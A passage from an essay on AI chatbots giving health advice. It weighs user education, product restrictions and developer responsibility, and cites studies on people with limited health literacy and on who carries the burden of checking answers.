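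Another proposal is to restrict what these products do. If a user sent blood results and asked for lifestyle advice, the app would give general advice and refer the results to a clinician. This would protect people from a wrong interpretation, but someone without a clinician would get no interpretation. The restriction may also fail, because the results may still influence the "general" advice once the model has processed them.

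### Who carries the burden

User education relies on people checking answers, which takes time, reading skill and often access to a professional. This is hardest for people who have the least of these. People with low health literacy may also get a less complete answer to begin with, as the MIRA tests suggested, and have fewer ways to improve it. Someone who is in pain or afraid may be unable to apply a lesson they understood when they learned it.

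Ayre and colleagues' results partly address this objection. Their participants had no university education, and the lesson showed no sign of working less well for those with limited health literacy, although only 103 participants were in that group. But the lesson taught people to avoid asking ChatGPT certain questions, which is much easier than recognising a bad answer. People with limited health literacy were also less inclined to use ChatGPT for lower-risk questions, with or without the lesson, so they may be missing its safest benefits.

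Moëll and Sand Aronsson reply that people will use these tools anyway, and that a ban would only push the practice out of sight. With hundreds of millions of people asking each week, this is a good reason to help current users now, but it doesn't mean that users should do the checking. Needle exchanges supply clean needles rather than teaching people to inspect dirty ones. Similarly, a chatbot should ask about diabetes before it recommends toast. Moëll and Sand Aronsson partly accept this, noting that their strategies also depend on developers and regulators.

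Flashman (2026), in *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation*, points out that Britain's National Health Service has no obvious mandate to teach people to use commercial chatbots, and asks whether it should do so anyway. If it did, the public would pay for teaching that the companies' products made necessary. Short lessons are probably still worth offering, because they are cheap and can help people using products whose developers provide few safeguards. But developers shouldn't count these lessons as a safeguard, and should test their products on people who have never had one.
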